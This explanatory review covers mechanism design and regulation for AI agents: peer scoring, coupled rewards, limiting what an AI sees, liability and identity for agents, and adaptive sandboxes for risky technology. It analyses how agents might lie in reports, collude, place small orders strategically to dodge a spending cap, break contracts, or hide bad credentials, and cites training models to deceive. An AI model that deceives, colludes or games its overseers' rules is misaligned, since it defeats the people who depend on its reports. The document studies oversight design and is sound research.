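With two agents, the designer can use what each knows about the other. In the paper's example of peer scoring, each agent privately sees a signal, H or L. Half the time the state is 1 and both see H. Otherwise the state is 0, and one agent, chosen at random, sees H while the other sees L. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. Left alone, both would take action 1 and be right half the time.

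An agent that sees H should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other saw H too. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H. Each report therefore amounts to a forecast of the other agent's report, and the mechanism scores it accordingly:

| | The other agent reports H | The other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Score for reporting L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw H expects a score of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L, while an agent that saw L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The mechanism then instructs both agents to take action 1 if both reported H and action 0 otherwise. A deduction cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and an unlimited penalty deters disobedience, so the human always gets the right actions.

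Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scoring can secure any plan the agents are able to carry out. The theorem requires that each type hold different beliefs about the other agents, that the designer know those beliefs, and that rewards have no upper limit. In the example, the two types' estimates of the chance that the other agent saw H differ by a third. If they differed by only one percentage point, the gain from telling the truth would be 0.0002 instead of 2/9, and the designer would need to scale up the scores about 1,100 times to outweigh the same temptation. Rewards for AI agents need not cost money, so scaling them up without limit is less absurd than it would be for people, but Bergemann and colleagues still present the result as a benchmark.

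There is some evidence that AI systems can do what is asked of them. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026), Morris says that AI agents understand very well what other AI agents can achieve. The paper also cites experiments by Qiu and colleagues, in which training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy that language models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive. The researchers used another model to estimate how one answer predicts another, so their designer didn't have to know the agents' beliefs.

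### Making rewards depend on both actions

Coupled rewards don't use reports. Suppose two agents both see θ, and the human wants both to choose it. Their biases are 0.2 and −0.2, so without a mechanism the total loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The designer doesn't know these numbers but knows that the biases are equal and opposite. A parameter η controls how strongly the rewards respond to disagreement. With η = 0.1, the paper's formula amounts here to fining each agent 4.5 times the squared gap between their actions. In the only equilibrium, the agents choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, and the total loss falls to 0.0008. A smaller η reduces it further.

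A fine for disagreement works here because the biases cancel. If both were 0.2, the agents would already agree, the fine would be zero, and the loss would stay at 0.08. The general result requires the pair of biases to lie on a known curve along which one falls as the other rises. The gap between the actions, divided by η, then equals the difference between the biases. This difference and the curve together determine both biases, and the rewards adjust to offset each one. The method draws on "Prices and Symmetries", a paper by Koh and Pedro Martinez-Bruera on taxing businesses whose activities affect one another. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when the biases can be any pair of numbers, which seems the more likely case.

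In another example, a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, and how much power the overseer should have depends on the biases of both.

### How well the model fits AI systems

All of this assumes that AI systems have preferences, and the evidence that these are stable is mixed. Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as shorthand for coherent behaviour, but also offer a literal reading, in which an AI system prefers whatever its training reinforced. They expect agents in markets to become more coherent, partly because a trader could repeatedly take money from an agent with circular preferences. Because measured preferences can change with the prompt, they suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt.

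This supports describing AI systems by their preferences, but a mechanism also depends on the agent behaving differently when the reward changes. Zhou and Ackerman promised prizes in a prompt and detected no such change. Rewards in training do change behaviour, but they may do so by changing the preferences that the theory treats as fixed. Permissions are least affected by this problem, because a spending limit binds an agent whatever it wants. The shop still needs some idea of the agent's bias to choose the right limit.

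The model is also static, while real agents act many times. Bergemann and colleagues reply that a whole sequence of actions can count as one choice, though they expect this to be hard to compute. They see a more serious problem if the designer revises the rules after watching the agent. Under the common cap of 0.71, for example, an agent with a bias of 0.4 never orders less than 0.4, while an agent with a bias of 0.1 does so 30% of the time. After ten orders with none below 0.4, the shop would be about 97% sure that it had the more biased agent and would want to cut the cap to 0.6. An agent that expected this would have a reason to place smaller orders at first.

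The paper avoids the problem by assuming that the designer can commit to the original rules. It cites earlier research on when a designer who can't commit can do equally well. The shop can do equally well without commitment if it sets the cap only once, because it would choose a cap of 0.71 anyway when every agent looks like the weaker one. For repeated dealings, Bergemann and colleagues call for a dynamic theory. "Memory Correlated Equilibrium", by Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, could contribute to one. Koh describes it as a framework for games in which players receive only private clues about where in the game they are.

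The model also leaves out unforeseen actions. The designer doesn't know which actions an agent can take but has a complete list of the possibilities. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped fund the paper, lists the robustness of safety mechanisms to unanticipated actions as an open problem. Bergemann and colleagues also name robustness to unknown abilities as a direction for future work.

Agents might also collude, as pricing algorithms may already do. In the peer-scoring example, both agents could agree always to report H. Each would then score 7/9 every time, more than the 2/3 that honest agents average. Neither could rely on the other, since either could raise its own score to 1 by switching to L. But agents that could read each other's code might enforce the agreement if they made it before seeing their signals. Collusion is less of a problem with the coupled rewards in the example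 above, where agents that maximized their combined payoff would each miss θ by about 0.01 instead of 0.02. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly show only that honest play is one possible equilibrium. They leave for later work the design of mechanisms in which honest play is the only equilibrium, which could deter collusion.

### Limiting what an AI can influence

A designer who doubts that an AI will respond to incentives can restrict its information instead. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. The AI wants either to help or to do as much harm as possible. The hospital decides which patient attributes to show it, and the AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The AI can lie, but its report must be consistent with what the hospital already knows.

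Suppose 30% of patients need the treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats by mistake. If the hospital shows the AI only an attribute that 10% of patients share, a helpful AI can get at most that 10% treated correctly, and a harmful one can get at most that 10% treated by mistake. The AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need it.

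Each extra patient the AI can influence adds as much to the possible harm as to the possible benefit, so a hospital that thinks the AI is more likely to be helpful than harmful should show it an attribute that covers the full 30%. Otherwise, the hospital should show it nothing. When closer to half of patients need treatment, the AI can do more harm by lying, and a compromise can be best. If 40% need it, full trust gains 0.4 per patient at best and loses 0.6 at worst, while an attribute that covers just under 20% of patients limits both to about 0.2. The hospital should trust the AI fully if the chance that it is harmful is below a third, choose the compromise if the chance is between a third and a half, and show it nothing if the chance is higher.

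This approach requires no rewards and no knowledge of how strongly the AI responds to them. But it allows for only two kinds of AI, a perfect ally and a perfect enemy. The purchasing agent with a bias of 0.25 is neither, and a shop that shut it out would double its own loss, from 0.042 to 0.083.

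## Identity, liability, licensing and limits for AI agents

Hadfield and Koh begin the last part of their chapter with the point that markets depend on legal institutions that people built for people. Trade requires property and contract law, and firms exist only because corporate law creates them. Legal identity is also an invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. Ancient Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents had no comparable system when the chapter was written, and Hadfield and Koh argue that agents will need one.

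### Who answers for a broken contract

Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million. The agent orders lamps from a factory for $80,000, then finds the same lamps elsewhere for $60,000 and refuses to pay. The factory has already made its lamps and can resell them for only $50,000, so it needs somebody to sue for the $30,000 it lost.

One option is to register every agent that makes contracts to an identified person or firm, who is liable for everything the agent does. The factory would look up the agent and sue the user. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and this user may never have imagined that the agent would break a contract. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require carelessness, has exceptions for unforeseeable events. Agency law also holds principals liable only for acts within the authority they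 gave an agent or appeared to give it. A purchasing manager probably has authority to order lamps but not a yacht, whereas the instruction "Make $1 million" doesn't specify which acts are authorized.

Hadfield and Koh think new liability rules may be necessary, and note that these would also affect developers. Making users pay in every case would give them a reason to choose agents that keep their promises. But users can't retrain an agent, and it is unclear how well they will be able to restrict what agents do.

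The other option is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, so that the factory can sue the agent itself. The agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize. If it holds only $5,000, the factory recovers only $5,000, and breaking the contract is still profitable because it saved $20,000. A compulsory deposit of $30,000 would fix this case, but somebody would have to set the amount before knowing what the agent might do. The money may also be gone before the court rules, because the user could withdraw it or, if only the agent has access, the agent could spend it. Hadfield and Koh describe both options and recommend neither.

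*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, adds a third possibility, which is to treat a group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. Several agents may have worked on the lamp order, one choosing the product, one negotiating and one handling payment. The fault could lie in an underlying model, bad data, a hacked agent or the way the agents interacted. Under this proposal the factory would no longer have to identify which of these caused the problem, although the group would still need money that a court could seize.

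Tomašev and colleagues also propose oversight in tiers. Automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators could freeze an account or a transaction, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. A freeze would help the factory, because the agent's money would still be there when a court ruled. They want tamper-proof ledgers of everything agents do, which they say would make the question of liability tractable but not settle it.

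### What a record can do

The factory might have refused the order if it had known that the agent had broken contracts before. Game theorists have shown that shared records can keep traders honest, because others can see bad behaviour and punish it. Suppose each honest contract earns the agent $8,000, and breaking this one gains it $20,000. If no supplier will deal with the agent afterwards, it loses $24,000 over the next three contracts, which is more than it gained.

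Permanent records can undermine cooperation, because an agent blacklisted by accident has nothing left to lose by cheating whoever still deals with it. Hadfield and Koh add that buyers may concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable records, and that erasing some records might sustain cooperation better. They also cite a model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it can sometimes survive among "medium-lived" ones.

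Records also depend on identity, since a user whose agent has a bad record could start a new agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents lasting digital identifiers and signed credentials. A marketplace could sign a statement that an agent had completed a sale, the agent would store it, and the next supplier could check the signature. This makes a good record hard to forge, but an agent that stores its own credentials can leave out the bad ones. Regulators would therefore need the power to revoke credentials, and Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law might ban dealings with unregistered agents. Hadfield and Koh leave open questions about how to design records, such as which ones should be hard to erase and whether agents should be able to sell their reputations.

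Technical standards for agent identity were at an early stage in late 2026. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks companies how they might identify agents and how agents differ from other software. The paper also proposes a demonstration project meant to produce a practical guide for businesses, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). The project would adapt existing login and permission standards and examine logs that trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 responses, but the project was still only planned in November, according to Identiverse's conference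 listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Logs that trace an agent's actions to a person could help the factory find the user, but they wouldn't determine whether the user has to pay.

### Licences and trade secrets

Licensing could prevent some of these disputes. Hadfield and Koh expect governments to consider minimum standards for training and testing agents. They suggest that agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure may need something like a professional licence. Some agents might have to trade only on approved platforms, where others could monitor them. Under such rules, an agent might need to pass a test on keeping contracts before it could place an $80,000 order.

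Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should do the licensing, how rules should change as agents improve, and whether some agents are too dangerous to allow into markets. A private regulator might keep up with the technology better, but if the firms it licenses can choose a more lenient competitor, it has a reason to be lenient too.

Hadfield and Koh argue that governments and academic researchers will need access to some of the information that AI companies keep secret. A regulator can crash-test a car without knowing how the factory works, but they argue that outsiders can't properly evaluate the largest AI models without access to the data and training methods, and that governments and universities can't afford to reproduce these models.

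When governments inspect drug factories or demand tax records, they have already decided what firms must do, and that decision determines what governments may see. They don't yet know whether or how to regulate AI, and they can't find out without information from AI companies. Hadfield and Koh leave economists to work out how much secrecy the law should protect, when to inspect and what to look for. They also warn that AI companies may manipulate what they share, as banks tend to game stress tests.

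### When the firm knows more than the regulator

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what rule a regulator should set if it can't see what the firm knows. Their model covers any risky technology, including AI, biotechnology and new financial products. A firm raises the technology's "level", which can represent the amount of research or the extent of deployment. The firm can't lower the level later, because people can't unlearn discoveries such as how to build a bomb. The firm learns about the dangers as it goes, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm may learn or how quickly.

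A small example shows the conflict. Suppose society gains l from a technology used at level l if the technology is safe and loses l² if it is dangerous. The firm gets the same gain but bears only half the loss, perhaps because, like the agent with $5,000, it can't pay for all the damage it does. If the technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, society's expected gain is l/2 − l²/2, which is highest at a level of 0.5, where it is 0.125. The firm's expected gain is l/2 − l²/4, so it prefers a level of 1, where society's expected gain is zero.

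Economists often recommend a tax in such cases. Here a tax of 0.25 per unit makes the firm stop at 0.5, as long as it learns nothing along the way.

Suppose a dangerous technology may give a warning sign during development, and the firm stops if it sees one. Each step without a warning makes the firm more confident that the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the damaging case "weak optimism", in which the firm's confidence grows just fast enough to keep it going. In the example, the taxed firm will go past level 1 if it is 62.5% sure the technology is safe, while society would want to be 67% sure. At level 3, the figures are 81% and 86%.

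If warnings arrive at exactly the rate that keeps the firm at its threshold, a dangerous technology has a 60% chance of getting past level 1 and a 7% chance of reaching level 10, where the loss is 100. If 10 is the highest possible level, society's expected loss is about 1.8 overall, and it grows as that maximum rises. A higher tax would weaken the effect, but with a tax of 0.5 per unit, a firm that faces even odds and learns nothing wouldn't start.

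A small difference in caution can cause this. In one of the paper's examples, also with a linear tax, the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. As the maximum level rises, society's worst expected outcome levels off if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but gets worse without limit if it is 1.4.

### No tax up to a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive sandbox, which leaves extra development untaxed up to a limit and forbids anything beyond it. Under their first theorem, the limit is the point where the regulator would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. In the example, the limit is 0.5 if the regulator expects to learn nothing.

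The proof compares the firm's choice with the regulator's. If the firm goes to the limit, society gets the same outcome as it would under the regulator's choice. If the firm stops earlier, it has learned something bad, and society would want to stop too because it has more to lose. So whatever the firm learns privately can only help society. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing extra and society's expected payoff is 0.125. If the firm knew the truth from the start, it would develop only a safe technology, and society's expected payoff would be 0.25.

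A tax below the limit could make a firm give up too early. At a level of 0.3, with nothing more to learn, society would want to continue as long as the technology was at least 37.5% likely to be safe. A firm that paid 0.25 per unit would give up once that probability fell to 42%.

The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns. If tests convinced it that the technology was 80% likely to be safe, and it expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the limit to 2. In an early version of the paper, from September 2024, Koh and Sanguanmoo also counted tax revenue as a benefit. The regulator then sets the limit to maximize the combined expected gain of the firm and society. In the example, that limit is 2/3, and the firm pays a fixed fee of 2/9 to take part.

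In the November 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the sandbox with other rules that give the same worst-case guarantee, such as a subsidy for development up to the same limit. A firm at level 0.3 would normally stop once it is 77% sure that the technology is dangerous, but with a subsidy of 0.25 per unit it continues until it is 96% sure. They prove that the sandbox never does worse than these other rules, whatever the firm learns, and sometimes does better. The comparison leaves out rules that switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding development.

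They also prove that the regulator doesn't have to commit to the sandbox in advance. Unlike the shop in the previous section, which wanted to tighten its agent's spending cap after watching the agent, the regulator has no reason to change the sandbox later. If the firm stops early, the regulator has no reason to push it further. If the firm reaches the limit, it may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has a reason to keep the limit.

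### What a limit costs and how to measure it

This protection can mean giving up large gains. If the firm does know the truth from the start and the highest possible level is 10, society would expect 5 with no limit and only 0.25 with the sandbox. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that little is lost when the regulator learns quickly, because the limit soon moves. They argue that when it learns slowly, rules without a hard limit risk the huge losses that weak optimism can cause.

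The second reply is convincing if the regulator has no idea what the firm will learn, but weaker if the regulator has good reason to think the firm will discover any danger early. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that robustness is often not a good guide to policy, but they defend it here because the possible losses are so large.

A limit must also apply to something the regulator can measure. In a drug trial, it can count patients. For AI, it could measure the computing power used in training, and Koh and Sanguanmoo note that regulators in the EU and US have set such thresholds. But a firm with a better training method could build a more dangerous system with the same computing power, and a limit on the number of users would not cover dangers inside the laboratory. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to limits on several quantities at once, though only for a regulator that learns nothing. To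 enforce any such limit, a regulator would need some of the access that trade secrecy now blocks.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add learning that comes with time alone. The regulator then caps how far the technology may advance in each period. Suppose the gains and losses in the example recur in each of two years, and everybody learns after the first year whether the technology is dangerous. A dangerous technology would do harm in both years, so the best limit for the first year falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. In the second year, the regulator lifts the limit if the technology is safe and keeps it otherwise. Waiting may also give people time to develop safeguards.

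Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that AI needs such a limit yet. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued development had taught people a great deal. Their own model gives a reason to be careful with this argument, since weak optimism also comes from an absence of harm. They leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

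### Sandboxes in practice

Governments already run regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under supervision and with reduced regulatory requirements, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* explains. Britain's financial regulator proposed the first in 2015, with tests lasting six months, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some version. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave member states until August 2026 to set up sandboxes for AI.

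Koh and Sanguanmoo see the main features of their rule in these sandbox programmes. Reduced requirements resemble the absence of a tax, limits on time or customer numbers resemble the hard limit, and a firm that wants to expand must produce evidence. But firms can choose whether to join a real sandbox, while the limit in the model binds every firm that develops the technology. The EU's sandboxes are also temporary testing environments, and a time limit alone doesn't restrict how far a firm can take the technology before the time runs out.

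Some evidence suggests that sandboxes help the firms in them. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that British participants raised 15% more capital, though this doesn't show whether customers were better off. They also cite a legal review which found that financial regulators had become "cheerleaders" for the firms they selected and had helped spread harmful products such as predatory loans. In the model, such support works like a subsidy below the limit, which makes firms slower to stop when they learn something bad.

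Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox" differently, to mean a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another, more or less sealed off from the human economy. They expect such markets to emerge by accident and with few barriers between them and the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to everybody else. They recommend starting with small supervised pilots, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy grid. In such a pilot, the regulator could apply Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule by capping the total value of the agents' trades and raising the cap as evidence came in. The total would be easy to measure because the operator could record every trade.
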